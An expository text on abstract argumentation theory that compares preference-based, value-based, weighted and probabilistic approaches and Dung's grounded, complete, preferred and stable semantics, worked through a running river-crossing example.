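Ignoring the attack is the oldest and most common approach. It goes back to *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-Based Argumentation*, the 1998 paper in which Leila Amgoud and Claudette Cayrol first added preferences to Dung's framework. The paper counts a set as conflict-free if each member is preferred to any attackers inside the set. The rationale is that a weak objection should not defeat a strong argument. The table shows the drawback, since the traveller again accepts both that the notice has lapsed and that the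 notice closes the bridge. The preference shows only that b is better supported than a, and it does not make the two compatible.

Amgoud and Vesic therefore proposed reversing the attack, so that the two arguments can never be accepted together. Zaninotto and colleagues use this fact in studying the opposite problem, finding preferences that would produce a known verdict. With reversal, no preferences can get both arguments in an attack accepted, because one still attacks the other whether the attack stays or is reversed. So some ranking of the four river arguments yields {b, d}, but none yields {a, b, d}.

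But reversal can give strong arguments too much power. Kaci, van der Torre and Villata's *Preference in Abstract Argumentation* describes a parent who forbids television on weekday evenings because the child has classes. The child replies that the classes have been cancelled. If the parent's argument ranks higher, reversal lets it defeat the reply, even though the parent has said nothing about the cancellation. Likewise, b contains nothing about whether the notice has lapsed.

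Kaci and colleagues propose keeping a one-way attack even when its target is stronger, so that the parent has to find a new argument. They concede that critics may find it unnatural for a weaker argument to win, and they also examine the mixed treatment in the last row. They compare the treatments under grounded, complete, preferred and stable semantics. Ignoring attacks violates conflict-freeness under all four, while the other three treatments satisfy it. They also ask whether adding preferences can make a reasoner lose arguments that belonged to every extension. Under grounded and complete semantics, this never happens if the reasoner keeps the attack. It can happen with reversal and with the mixed treatment. In the table's example, a belongs to every preferred extension without the preference, but not with either of these treatments.

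### Values and the limits of preference

Preferences can also come from values. In the value-based frameworks that Trevor Bench-Capon published in 2003, each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. Suppose a and b promote safety, c promotes saving time and d promotes saving money. Every audience accepts a, which has no attackers, and rejects b, because a attacks it and promotes the same value. Audiences that rank time above money accept c, and those that rank money above time accept d. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about the route and agree about the notice.

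If a is removed and the audience ranks time first, the attack of b on c fails, so the audience accepts b and c together. This doesn't make sense, because b is an argument that the bridge is closed, and the bridge stays closed however the audience ranks its values. Accepting both would make sense if b were a warning that the bridge is icy, since a person in a hurry may acknowledge the risk and cross anyway.

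Modgil and Prakken apply preferences to some types of attack but not others. When two arguments support opposite conclusions, preferences are a sensible way to decide between them. For example, an argument about penguins should be preferred to one about birds in general when the question is whether Tweety flies. An undercutting attack is different because it is already a reason not to draw the target's inference. Cancelling the attack because its target is stronger would contradict the preference that the attack expresses. In the river example, a undercuts b, so the road authority's standing cannot protect b from the attack, and preferences apply only to the rebuttal between c and d.

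Modgil and Prakken also test conflict-freeness against all the original attacks and use preferences only to decide which attacks need an answer. Earlier systems, including Prakken's 2010 version of ASPIC+, first used preferences to delete failed attacks and then tested for conflicts.

This solution works less well on a bare graph. Suppose a modeller can't see that a undercuts b, and so lets b's higher rank cancel the attack. Neither argument then has an attacker that needs an answer, so every complete extension must contain both. But a's attack on b still counts as a conflict, so no conflict-free set contains both, and there is no complete extension. Dung's proof that defence never creates a conflict fails here because it relies on every attack needing an answer. Modgil and Prakken show that, under certain assumptions, their version of ASPIC+ keeps the main properties of Dung's theory and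 satisfies the rationality postulates. They conclude that a proper treatment of preferences must take the structure of arguments into account.

### A budget for inconsistency

Dunne and colleagues assign strength to the attacks instead of the arguments. In their example, the argument for buying a house is that it is well located, large enough and affordable. The argument against is that it has subsidence that would be prohibitively expensive to repair. Each argument is strong by itself, and each attacks the other, so the grounded extension is empty. But the subsidence is a much better reason not to buy than the location is to buy, and a weight on each attack can record this difference.

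A modeller can sometimes calculate the weights from the degree of conflict. Dunne and colleagues give the example of an argument that relies on three facts. The degree of conflict is 1/3 for an attack that denies one of the facts and 1 for an attack that denies all three.

The reasoner then chooses an *inconsistency budget* β and may disregard any set of attacks whose total weight is at most β. Dung's original theory corresponds to a budget of 0. Suppose the weights at the river are 1 for d → c, 2 for c → d, 3 for a → b and 4 for b → c. The table lists the grounded extensions that each budget adds.

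| Budget | Attacks the reasoner can now drop | New grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | {a} |
| 1 | d → c | {a, c} |
| 2 | c → d | {a, d} |
| 3 | both c → d and d → c | {a, c, d} |
| 3 | a → b | {a, b, d} |

With a budget of 1, the traveller chooses the bridge. With a budget of 3, the traveller can also accept both routes, or accept b together with the argument that refutes it.

Dunne and colleagues recommend preferring solutions that need a smaller budget, which here means {a, c}. This gives the traveller a useful answer where grounded semantics gives none, and it still excludes the arguments that a and c attack. However, a budget measures only the total weight of the dropped attacks. It therefore doesn't capture the difference in kind between dropping one of the two attacks between c and d, which breaks a tie, and dropping both, which allows a contradiction. We could still check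 each solution against the original attacks, as Modgil and Prakken do with preferences.

Sometimes a budget yields a stable extension only if the reasoner accepts arguments that conflict in the original graph. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) gives an example with three arguments in a ring, x → y → z → x, which has no stable extension. With a budget of 3, the reasoner can drop x → y and y → z, which have a combined weight of 3. Only z → x remains, so {y, z} is stable, even though y attacked z in the original graph. Dropping any single arrow also makes a conflicting pair stable. Without x → y, for example, the stable extension is {x, y}.

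The method also takes more computation. A simple procedure finds the ordinary grounded extension quickly, but deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one grounded extension within a budget is NP-complete, according to *ConArg* (2012). No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly.

### Accepting conflicts on purpose

Approaches based on preferences or budgets remove some arrows and then apply the exclusion principle to the rest. Ofer Arieli's *conflict-tolerant semantics* keeps all the arrows and drops the principle. It still requires a set to defend its members, so it can allow {a, c, d}. Ordinary labellings can't represent this set, because c and d are each accepted and also attacked by an accepted argument. They need a further label for arguments that are both in and out.

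Arieli, in *Towards Constraints Handling by Conflict Tolerance in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, defends this with *integrity constraints*, outside requirements on the answer. He shows that even very simple constraints can be impossible to meet without accepting some conflict. Suppose the traveller must send a supervisor a file that includes the case for each route. Then c and d must both be accepted, but no conflict-free set contains both. Of the sets that defend all their members, only {a, c, d} does.

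The example also shows the proposal's limits, since the supervisor can use a file containing both arguments but the traveller can't act on both. If "accept" means "keep on record", exclusion is the wrong rule. But if it means "act on" or "believe", nobody can meet a constraint that requires both c and d, and a reasoner would do better to report this than to accept both. Conflict-tolerant semantics is most useful for storing and summarising disputes, where dropping one side would lose information.

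### Degrees of belief

Another alternative replaces acceptance with a degree of belief. In the epistemic approach to probabilistic argumentation, which Anthony Hunter and Matthias Thimm helped to develop, P(x) is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly a person believes argument x. The counterpart of exclusion is a condition on every attack x → y:

if P(x) > ½, then P(y) ≤ ½.

A person who believes a to degree 0.9 may believe b to degree ½ at most. The condition also caps belief in a at ½ when belief in b is above ½. If a person accepts exactly the arguments with P above ½, the accepted set is conflict-free. Every conflict-free set also arises this way, because assigning 1 to its members and 0 to everything else meets the condition.

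The threshold of ½ comes from ordinary probability. If two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so they cannot both exceed ½. With a threshold of 0.4, a person could accept the bridge and the ferry at 0.45 each. This reasoning applies directly to c and d, but not to a and the conclusion of b, because someone who has seen barriers on the bridge can be sure both that the notice has lapsed and that the bridge is closed. P therefore has to measure belief in an argument, including its step from reasons to conclusion, not just belief in its conclusion.

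The condition corresponds to non-acceptance in the earlier table, since belief in b can stay at exactly ½ however strongly a person believes a. A stricter condition, P(x) + P(y) ≤ 1, is closer to rejection because it limits belief in b to at most 0.1 when belief in a is 0.9.

Graded belief lets people express doubt that the labels in, out and undecided cannot, but it still allows an undefended set to be accepted. The values P(a) = 0.3, P(b) = 0.7, P(c) = 0.2 and P(d) = 0.8 meet both conditions, and the accepted set is again {b, d}. One way to exclude this set is to require full belief in any argument without attackers, which makes P(a) = 1 and limits P(b) to at most ½.

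## How a set of arguments defends its members

A set of arguments S *defends* an argument x if, for every argument y that attacks x, some argument in S attacks y. Dung calls such an x "acceptable with respect to S". The argument x need not belong to S, and every set, even the empty one, defends every argument that has no attackers.

Dung assumes that a rational agent accepts an argument only if the agent's accepted arguments, including that one, can counter every attack on it. The accepted arguments must therefore form a set that defends all its members. An *admissible* set is a conflict-free set that does this.

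To find the admissible sets at the river, take each argument in turn and ask what a set must contain to defend it.

- Nothing attacks a, so every set defends a.
- Only a attacks b, and nothing attacks a, so no set defends b.
- Both b and d attack c. Only a attacks b and only c attacks d, so a set defends c exactly when it contains both a and c.
- Only c attacks d. The attackers of c are b and d, so a set defends d exactly when it contains b or d.

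An admissible set therefore never contains b, and it contains a whenever it contains c. It also cannot contain both c and d, because it must be conflict-free. Five of the eight subsets of {a, c, d} are admissible: ∅, {a}, {d}, {a, c} and {a, d}.

An admissible set can leave out arguments that it could accept. Under {d}, the traveller takes the ferry and has no opinion about the notice, even though no argument attacks a. The empty set is admissible in every framework.

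### The Fundamental Lemma

Dung's Fundamental Lemma describes how admissible sets can grow. If an admissible set S defends two arguments x and y, then S ∪ {x} is also admissible and still defends y.

1. S defends all its own members, because it is admissible, and it defends x by assumption. So S ∪ {x} is a subset of F(S), the set of all arguments that S defends.
2. F(S) is conflict-free whenever S is, as the earlier proof about defence and conflict showed. A subset of a conflict-free set is conflict-free, so S ∪ {x} is too.
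3. Adding x to S takes away none of the counterattacks that S already makes. So S ∪ {x} defends everything that S defends, including the members of S, x and y.
4. S ∪ {x} is therefore conflict-free and defends all its members, so it is admissible, and it defends y.

The lemma lets a reasoner add defended arguments one at a time, in any order, without ever having to remove one. Conflict-free sets don't have this property. Starting from {d}, the traveller could add either a or b without creating a conflict, but adding one rules out the other. The lemma doesn't apply to b, because {d} doesn't defend it.

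The lemma justifies extending {d} to {a, d}, but not {a} to {a, c}, because d attacks c and a does not attack d. The set {a, c} is admissible only because c itself attacks d. The traveller can choose to add c, but doing so rules out the ferry.

In a finite framework, a reasoner who keeps adding defended arguments eventually reaches a *complete extension*, an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. Dung also uses the lemma to show that every admissible set lies inside some preferred extension, an admissible set that isn't part of a larger one. So to show that a reasonable person could choose the ferry, it is enough to point to {d}, without settling the argument over the notice.

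### The characteristic function

Dung calls F the *characteristic function* of a framework. The table compares S with F(S) for the five admissible sets in the river example and for two other sets.

| S | F(S) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | {a} | S leaves out an argument it defends. |
| {d} | {a, d} | S leaves out an argument it defends. |
| {c} | {a} | S contains an argument it does not defend. |
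| {a} | {a} | equal |
| {a, c} | {a, c} | equal |
| {a, d} | {a, d} | equal |
| {a, c, d} | {a, c, d} | equal, but S contains a conflict |

A conflict-free set S is admissible exactly when S ⊆ F(S), meaning that it defends everything it contains. If S = F(S), then S is a *fixed point* of F, and it also contains everything it defends. The complete extensions are the conflict-free fixed points, which in the river example are {a}, {a, c} and {a, d}. Dung describes them as the positions of a confident agent who believes everything they can defend. The set {a, c, d} is also a fixed point, but c and d conflict, so the definition has to require conflict-freeness separately.

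F is *monotone*, meaning that if S ⊆ T, then F(S) ⊆ F(T). If S defends x, then each attacker of x is attacked by some member of S. That member is also in T, so T defends x as well. In the river example, ∅ ⊆ {d}, and F(∅) = {a} is a subset of F({d}) = {a, d}.

If S is admissible, then S ⊆ F(S), and monotonicity gives F(S) ⊆ F(F(S)) and so on, so each set in the sequence S, F(S), F(F(S)), … contains the one before it. In a finite framework the sequence must stop growing, and it stops at a complete extension. This is the smallest complete extension containing S, because any complete extension E ⊇ S satisfies F(S) ⊆ F(E) = E, and the same step applies to every later set in the sequence. The sequence from {d} reaches {a, d} after one step, and the sequence from ∅ reaches {a}, the smallest fixed point of F.

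F is monotone only while the graph stays the same, so a theory of nonmonotonic reasoning can be built around it. If somebody at the river produces an unanswered argument against a, the graph changes, F(∅) no longer contains a, and the traveller has to withdraw a.

### Two rules for labels

Labels give another way to define complete extensions. Martin Caminada's two rules, from Caminada (2006), *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, are:

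- An argument is *in* if and only if all its attackers are *out*.
- An argument is *out* if and only if at least one of its attackers is *in*.

Every other argument is *undecided*. An undecided argument therefore has no attacker that is in and at least one that is undecided.

In the river example, a is in because it has no attackers, so b is out. Since b is out, c is in exactly when d is out, and d is in exactly when c is out. This allows three labellings: c in and d out, c out and d in, or both undecided. They correspond to the sets {a, c}, {a, d} and {a}.

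The match with complete extensions holds in every framework. Let S be the set of arguments that are in. By the second rule, the arguments that are out are exactly those that S attacks. By the first rule, an argument is in exactly when S attacks all its attackers, meaning S defends it, so S = F(S). Conversely, the standard labelling of a complete extension satisfies both rules. Caminada proves this correspondence is one-to-one.

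The labelling rules don't mention conflict-freeness, but they imply it. If x is in and x → y, the second rule makes y out, so y cannot also be in. Being out means that y is rejected, not just that it isn't accepted. The derivation assumes that no argument can be both in and out, which Arieli's conflict-tolerant semantics does not require.

Admissible sets correspond to a weaker pair of rules, with "only if" in place of "if and only if". An argument may be in only if all its attackers are out, and out only if some attacker is in, but the reasoner may leave any argument undecided. Baroni and colleagues list seven such labellings for the river graph. Two of them have the accepted set {a}, one with b out and the other with b undecided. Another two have the accepted set {a, d} and differ on b in the same way. The weaker rules still prevent a reasoner from accepting conflicting arguments, but they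 don't force the reasoner to reject b after accepting a.

Caminada interprets a labelling that satisfies the full rules as a reasonable point of view. Other people may disagree with it, but its holder can answer any challenge from within the position. According to Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, Pollock had already assigned the labels "in" and "out" to the steps of arguments in the 1990s, and the idea goes back to Jon Doyle's 1979 work on truth maintenance.

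### Arguments that defend themselves

Only d itself defends d against c, because agent 2 can answer "take the bridge" only by repeating "take the ferry". Dung's definition counts this as a defence, which is a reasonable way to describe a standoff where either side can maintain its position. But it gives the traveller no independent reason to prefer the ferry.

Pietro Baroni and Massimiliano Giacomin introduced a stricter condition, *strong admissibility*, which excludes this kind of defence. In Caminada's version, S is strongly admissible if, for every x in S, some strongly admissible subset of S ∖ {x} defends x. The definition is recursive and starts from the empty set, which meets the condition automatically because it has no members.

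In the river example, only ∅ and {a} are strongly admissible. The set {a} qualifies because a has no attackers, so the empty set defends it. The set {d} fails because removing d leaves the empty set, which does not defend d against c. The set {a, c} fails because b and d both attack c, and removing c leaves {a}, which attacks only b. The set {a, d} fails because removing d leaves {a}, which does not attack c.

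Because the defending subset must itself be strongly admissible, the definition also excludes longer circles. Suppose that two witnesses, x and y, each discredit the other's only critic, so the attacks run x → q → y → p → x. The set {x, y} is admissible, and neither member has to defend itself, because x defends y by attacking q and y defends x by attacking p. But {x, y} is not strongly admissible, because only {y} could defend x, and {y} is not strongly admissible when nothing in it attacks q. The same reasoning applies to y and {x}.

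A *min-max numbering* makes such circles visible. Starting from an admissible labelling, it gives a number to every argument that is in or out:

- If x is in, its number is one more than the *largest* number among its attackers, or 1 if it has none.
- If x is out, its number is one more than the *smallest* number among its attackers that are in.

The first rule uses the largest number because an accepted argument needs an answer to every attacker. The second uses the smallest because one accepted attacker is enough to reject an argument.

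With only a accepted and b rejected, a gets 1 and b gets 2. If c is also accepted and d rejected, c's number must be one more than the larger of b's and d's numbers, while d's number must be one more than c's. Baroni and colleagues try 2 for d, which makes c 3 and therefore d 4. Any other finite guess is also too small, so c and d both get ∞. A labelling is strongly admissible exactly when no argument gets ∞. If d did not attack c, the numbers for a, b, c and d would be 1, 2, 3 and 4, and {a, c} would be strongly admissible.

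When the numbers are finite, each verdict can be traced back to arguments that nothing attacks, which helps explain it. Caminada and Harikrishnan (2022), in *Strong Admissibility, a Tractable Algorithmic Approach (proofs)*, give an example in which only E attacks F, and both C and D attack E. Nothing attacks D, but C needs A to defend it against B. The sets {A, C, F} and {D, F} are both strongly admissible, so either one justifies accepting F. F has the number 5 in the first set and 3 in the second, and a person who wants to know why F is accepted would probably prefer the second.

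The largest strongly admissible set is always the grounded extension, which is {a} in the river example. A reasoner can therefore show that an argument belongs to the grounded extension by finding any strongly admissible set that contains it. The whole grounded extension would also do, but Caminada and Harikrishnan point out that it is the longest such explanation.

### The dispute over reinstatement

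In the river example, agent 3's news about the notice removes b's attack on c. This is an example of *reinstatement*, in which an argument recovers when its attackers are defeated. All of Dung's semantics rely on reinstatement, but John Horty argued that it can give wrong answers. His *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001) criticises two systems for legal reasoning, one by Prakken and Sartor and the other by Kowalski and Toni. Prakken reports Horty's examples and replies to them in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*.

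Horty objects only to *direct* reinstatement, in which the arguments clash over their final conclusions. For example, suppose there are three arguments: Tweety flies because it is a bird, Tweety doesn't fly because it is a penguin, and Tweety flies because it is a magic penguin. More specific information takes priority, so the penguin argument defeats the bird argument, and the magic penguin argument defeats the penguin argument. This makes the bird argument acceptable again. Its conclusion is right but its reason is wrong, because Tweety flies by magic, not because birds generally fly.

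One could put up with a bad reason for a true conclusion, but in another of Horty's examples the conclusion is bad too:

- Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires.
- New Microsoft employees tend to have less than half a million dollars.
- New Microsoft employees in department X tend to have at least half a million.

For a new employee in department X, the third generalisation defeats the second, which had defeated the first, so reinstatement leads to the conclusion that this person is a millionaire. Nothing in the example supports that conclusion. Under the third generalisation, the person is richer than other new employees, but not as rich as employees in general.

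Prakken agrees that the conclusion is wrong but attributes the error to the graph. Being new is a reason to set aside the generalisation about all employees, whatever else is true of the person, so the graph should include a further argument that undercuts the first one. Working in department X does not defeat this undercutter, because a new employee in department X is still a new employee. Once the modeller adds the undercutter, the first argument remains rejected and the reasoner concludes only that the person has at least half a million.

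The same repair works on a harder case. Larry is a public defender who rents a home in Brentwood, a wealthy neighbourhood. Lawyers and Brentwood residents tend to be rich, but public defenders and Brentwood tenants do not. Each argument that Larry is rich loses to a more specific argument that he isn't. But the lawyer argument and the tenant argument attack each other, as do the public defender argument and the resident argument. The two arguments that he is rich therefore defend each other and form an admissible set. Horty's own approach discards each of them as soon as its more specific rival defeats it, which leaves the conclusion that Larry isn't rich. Prakken gets the same result by adding two undercutters, one against the lawyer argument and one against the resident argument.

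Prakken warns against defending a theory by adding attacks until the answer looks right. He needs a general rule for when to add an undercutter, and Pollock had supplied one for statistics. Under Pollock's "subproperty defeater", as Prakken and Horty describe it, conflicting statistics about a subclass undercut an inference from statistics about the larger class. This rule covers the examples of the birds, the Microsoft employees and Larry.

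Prakken also gives examples in which reinstatement seems correct. Suppose theft justifies up to six years in prison, theft out of poverty justifies no more than three years, and theft during a riot justifies only sentences of more than four years. Each rule outranks the one before it. For a poor person who steals during a riot, a sentence between four and six years seems right. The six-year limit comes from the first rule, which applies again once the third has defeated the second. In another example, John says the suspect stabbed the victim. Bob, a more credible witness, says the suspect did not kill the victim, and Al, who is more credible still, says the suspect did. Since Al's testimony overrules Bob's, it seems reasonable to believe John.

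If a modeller draws only the conflicts between conclusions, the theft case and the Microsoft case have the same graph, in which one argument attacks a second, which attacks a third. A semantics based only on the graph must therefore treat them alike. Abolishing reinstatement would correct the result in the Microsoft case but make it wrong in the theft case, so the modeller has to represent the difference when building the graph. This is a good reason to agree with Prakken about where the repair belongs. The theory then depends on rules for drawing graphs, and these are clearer for statistics than for morality or testimony.

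Horty's alternative can wrongly accept an argument when the case against it is still unresolved. Dixon is a Quaker and a Republican, so there are equally strong arguments that he is a pacifist and that he isn't. If he is a pacifist, he has no gun. He also lives in Chicago, which is a weaker reason to think that he has one. Horty's method discards the pacifist argument because an equally strong argument opposes it. Nothing then opposes the Chicago argument, so the reasoner concludes that Dixon has a gun, even though it is still undecided whether he is a pacifist. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta call arguments such as the one for pacifism "zombies", because they are neither alive nor fully dead. Caminada's labels avoid the problem by leaving both arguments about pacifism undecided. The argument that Dixon has no gun is then undecided too, and the Chicago argument cannot be in while one of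 its attackers is undecided.

The two sides also disagree about what a counterexample proves. Horty tests a logic against intuitions about particular cases. Prakken replies that these intuitions often rely on unstated information, and that extra information can legitimately overturn any defeasible conclusion, so he suggests treating reinstatement as a rule of thumb, which a single bad case doesn't refute. This makes the rule almost too easy to defend, because a defender can explain away any counterexample by saying that an attack was left out. The reply is convincing only where the missing attack follows from a rule that someone could have stated beforehand, as it does with Pollock's principle.

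### Rejecting an argument out of doubt

A complete extension must include every argument it defends, and so every argument without attackers. The traveller at the river must therefore accept a, even if agent 3 seems vague and unreliable, unless someone turns that suspicion into an argument against a. Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026) object in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* that people may reasonably reject an argument because they doubt one of its premises.

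In one example, the first argument is that a violin is a Stradivarius because Alex says so, and the second is that the violin is expensive because it is a Stradivarius. Nothing attacks either argument, so every complete extension contains both. But a listener might suspect that Alex knows nothing about violins without having enough evidence for a counterargument.

Admissibility already allows the listener to leave out the first argument, but it is too permissive in another way. It also allows the listener to accept that the violin is a Stradivarius and ignore the second argument, although its only premise is something the listener has just accepted. Müller and colleagues therefore record the premises and conclusion of each argument, and say that a set *supports* an argument if the sentences in the set include all its premises. An admissible set is *weakly coherent* if it contains every argument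 that meets three conditions:

- the set supports the argument;
- the set defends the argument;
- no sentence in the set denies that the argument's conclusion follows from its premises.

*Strong coherence* drops the second condition, so support alone can oblige a person to accept an argument. Suppose a newspaper reports that Clara said Anne-Sophie owns the violin, while Diego says Hilary owns it. Under weak coherence, a reader may accept that Clara made the statement and take no position on who the owner is. Under strong coherence, a reader who accepts that Clara made the statement must also accept the inference that Anne-Sophie is the owner. Weak coherence seems closer to ordinary judgement here, since people often believe that a witness said something without deciding whether it is true.

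Every complete extension is weakly coherent, and every weakly coherent set is admissible. The largest weakly coherent sets are exactly the preferred extensions, so doubt makes no difference to a reasoner who wants to accept as many arguments as possible.

In the river example, assume that no argument's premises appear in another argument, so support plays no role. All five admissible sets are then weakly coherent. A traveller who doubts a may accept only the ferry argument, {d}, or nothing. The bridge argument, c, is unavailable because it needs a to answer the closure notice. Doubting b doesn't help, because under these definitions only an argument can answer an objection. A traveller who suspects that agent 2 misread the notice, but has no argument to show it, still cannot accept c without a.

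Müller and colleagues call their notion of doubt very generous, because a person can always avoid a conclusion by doubting a premise. They suggest separating sentences that people may freely doubt from a common ground that everyone must accept, perhaps with an exception for sentences that are attacked. If the three agents and the traveller all treat the lapse of the notice as common ground, ∅ and {d} are excluded and only the three complete extensions remain.

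## Choosing between grounded, complete, preferred and stable semantics

The river crossing has three complete extensions: {a}, {a, c} and {a, d}. A reasonable person could hold any of them, but a traveller deciding whether to take the bridge needs to know which ones to consider. Dung's other three semantics each select some of the complete extensions.

| Semantics | As a set of arguments | As a labelling |
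|---|---|---|
| Complete | a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends | an argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when some attacker is in |
| Grounded | the smallest complete extension | the complete labelling with the fewest arguments in |
| Preferred | a complete extension that no other one strictly contains | a complete labelling with as many arguments in as possible |
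| Stable | a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it | a complete labelling with nothing undecided |

"Fewest" and "as many as possible" refer to set containment, not to the number of arguments. The same framework may have one preferred extension with two arguments and another with ten, as long as neither contains the other.

If one complete labelling accepts every argument that another accepts, it also rejects every argument that the other rejects, because an argument is out exactly when an accepted argument attacks it. The converse holds because an argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out. The grounded labelling therefore has the fewest arguments out as well as the fewest in, and so the most undecided. A preferred labelling likewise has as many arguments out as possible.

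### Building the grounded extension

A reasoner can find the grounded extension of a finite framework without listing the complete extensions first:

1. Label every argument without attackers in.
2. Label every argument that they attack out.
3. Label in any remaining argument whose attackers are all out, and label out whatever it attacks.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes, and label the rest undecided.

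In the river example, a is in and b is out after the first two steps. The procedure then stops because c and d attack each other and neither is out, so the grounded extension is {a}.

Now suppose a fisherman adds an unattacked argument f, that the ferry is not running today. Since f attacks d, the first two steps label a and f in, and b and d out. Both attackers of c are now out, so c is in. The grounded extension is {a, c, f}, and no argument is undecided.

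These rounds produce the sequence of sets ∅, F(∅), F(F(∅)), and so on. In a finite framework, the sequence stops growing at the grounded extension, which is the smallest complete extension. Dung showed that the union of these sets is also the grounded extension in an infinite framework if each argument has only finitely many attackers.

### Verdicts on the river crossing

| Semantics | Extensions | Skeptically accepted | Credulously accepted |
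|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | {a}, {a, c}, {a, d} | a | a, c, d |
| Grounded | {a} | a | a |
| Preferred | {a, c}, {a, d} | a | a, c, d |
| Stable | {a, c}, {a, d} | a | a, c, d |

All four agree that the traveller should accept a and that no one can accept b. They differ only on c and d.

Complete semantics gives the same skeptical verdicts as grounded semantics in every framework, because the grounded extension is complete and is contained in every other complete extension. Its credulous verdicts always match those of preferred semantics, because every complete extension is contained in a preferred one. Complete semantics is therefore unnecessary for someone who wants only a yes or no for each argument. It is useful for listing all the defensible positions, including those that leave some arguments undecided.

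### How the four are related

Every stable extension is preferred, and every preferred extension is complete. Both proofs are short.

**Every stable extension is also a preferred extension.** A stable extension S is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside itself. Any attacker of a member must lie outside S, so S attacks it back and is admissible. Any set that strictly contains S includes an argument that S attacks, so it is not conflict-free. S is therefore a maximal admissible set, and so a preferred extension.

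Every preferred extension is complete. Let E be a preferred extension, meaning an admissible set that no other admissible set strictly contains, and suppose E defends an argument x. By the Fundamental Lemma, E ∪ {x} is also admissible, so x must already be in E. E therefore contains every argument it defends, which makes it complete.

The second proof also shows that the table's definition of preferred extensions as the largest complete extensions is equivalent to the earlier definition of them as the largest admissible sets. Not every complete extension is preferred, and not every preferred extension is stable. At the river, {a} is complete but not preferred. A framework with one argument that attacks itself has the empty set as its only preferred extension, and the empty set is not stable because it doesn't attack that argument.

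Grounded and preferred extensions always exist. The procedure above always ends in a grounded extension. A preferred extension exists because the empty set is admissible and every admissible set lies inside a preferred extension. In an infinite framework, a reasoner could keep enlarging an admissible set forever, but Caminada points out that the union of an ever-growing sequence of admissible sets is also admissible. Zorn's lemma, a standard result in set theory, then guarantees an admissible set that cannot be enlarged further.

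### When stable semantics gives no answer

A framework can lack a stable extension because of an argument unrelated to the question at hand. Suppose someone at the river makes an argument s about tomorrow's weather, and s attacks only itself. No conflict-free set contains s, and no other argument attacks it. The framework therefore has no stable extension, so stable semantics gives no result even for a. The grounded extension is still {a}, and the preferred extensions are still {a, c} and {a, d}.

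The effect is subtler when a stable extension remains. Suppose instead that s is a remark about the bridge and that c attacks it. The set {a, c} now attacks every argument outside itself, so it is stable. The set {a, d} doesn't attack s, so it is no longer stable, although it is still preferred. Under stable semantics the traveller must take the bridge, only because c attacks a remark that nobody could have accepted anyway. I know of no reading of the example on which this is good advice, since the case for the ferry is no weaker than before.

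Some researchers in logic programming held that a knowledge base without a stable extension must contain a mistake. Dung disagreed, and gave the example of three people who are each in love with the next in a circle, so that no arrangement of marriages among them is stable. A knowledge base that describes this situation accurately has no stable extension, but preferred semantics still gives an answer for everybody outside the circle.

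Stable semantics fits problems in which a partial answer is useless. For example, an administrator who assigns medical graduates to hospitals needs a place for each of them. The administrator also wants to know if no stable assignment exists, which the lack of a stable extension would show.

### When the choice makes no difference

Dung proved that all four semantics coincide if the framework contains no infinite chain of attacks, meaning no endless sequence in which each argument is attacked by the next. In a finite framework this amounts to having no cycles. The proof is by contradiction:

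1. Let G be the grounded extension, and suppose some argument x is neither in G nor attacked by G.
2. G does not defend x, since otherwise x would be in G. So x has an attacker y that G does not attack.
3. This y is not in G either, because G does not attack x. So y is in the same situation as x, and it has an attacker of the same kind, and so on forever.
4. No such endless chain exists, so G attacks everything outside itself and is stable.
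5. Every complete extension contains G, and no conflict-free set is larger than a stable extension. G is therefore the only complete extension.

The four semantics can agree even when a framework contains a cycle. With the fisherman's argument f added, c and d still attack each other, but the grounded extension {a, c, f} attacks both other arguments, so it is the only extension under each of the four semantics. The choice of semantics matters only when the grounded labelling leaves an argument undecided.

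The original river crossing leaves c and d undecided, so grounded and preferred semantics give different answers. Preferred and stable semantics still agree, because the framework has no odd cycles. This holds for every finite framework without odd cycles, where an argument that attacks itself counts as a cycle of length one. Suppose such a framework had a preferred extension E that left some arguments undecided:

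1. Every undecided argument has an undecided attacker. Otherwise E would defend it and would contain it.
2. Since the framework is finite, tracing attackers backwards leads to a group of undecided arguments that can all reach one another along attacks, and that no undecided argument from outside the group attacks.
3. Because the group has no odd cycle, it splits into two sides, and every attack inside it runs from one side to the other.
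4. Take either side. It is conflict-free. It also answers every attack from the other side, because each argument there has an attacker in the group, and that attacker must be on the chosen side.
5. E attacks no undecided argument, and no undecided argument attacks E, since E would then attack it in return. Adding the chosen side to E therefore gives a larger admissible set, which contradicts the choice of E.

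Dung's own version also covers infinite frameworks. He calls an argument *controversial* with respect to another if it both indirectly attacks and indirectly defends it, meaning that chains of attacks of both odd and even length lead from the first to the second. Preferred and stable extensions coincide if there is no endless sequence of arguments in which each is controversial with respect to the one before. If there are no controversial arguments, the grounded extension also contains exactly the arguments found in every preferred extension. The river crossing meets this stricter condition because every attack runs between {a, c} and {b, d}.

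### Three routes

The rule about odd cycles does not cover choices among three or more exclusive options, which are very common. Suppose a fifth argument, g, recommends wading across at a ford. The traveller can use only one route, so c, d and g all attack one another, and c → d → g → c is an odd cycle. The preferred extensions {a, c}, {a, d} and {a, g} are still all stable.

According to Baroni and colleagues, preferred and stable semantics agree in a finite framework if no argument attacks itself and every attack that belongs to a cycle is mutual. Disputes always meet this condition when arguments only rebut one another and a single ranking that allows ties decides which rebuttals fail. In a cycle, each argument ranks at least as high as the one it attacks, so all of them tie and every attack is mutual.

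Undercutting attacks, or arguments that nobody can rank against each other, can produce cycles with some one-way attacks. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree*, give conditions that cover many of these. Their method generalises Dung's idea of a controversial argument. Dung considers all chains of attacks of even length, whereas they allow other collections of chains, such as those made up only of one-way attacks. For finite frameworks in which no argument attacks itself, two of their results are easy to check on a drawing. Preferred and stable semantics agree if either

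- every cycle contains at least one mutual attack, or
- every odd cycle contains at least two mutual attacks.

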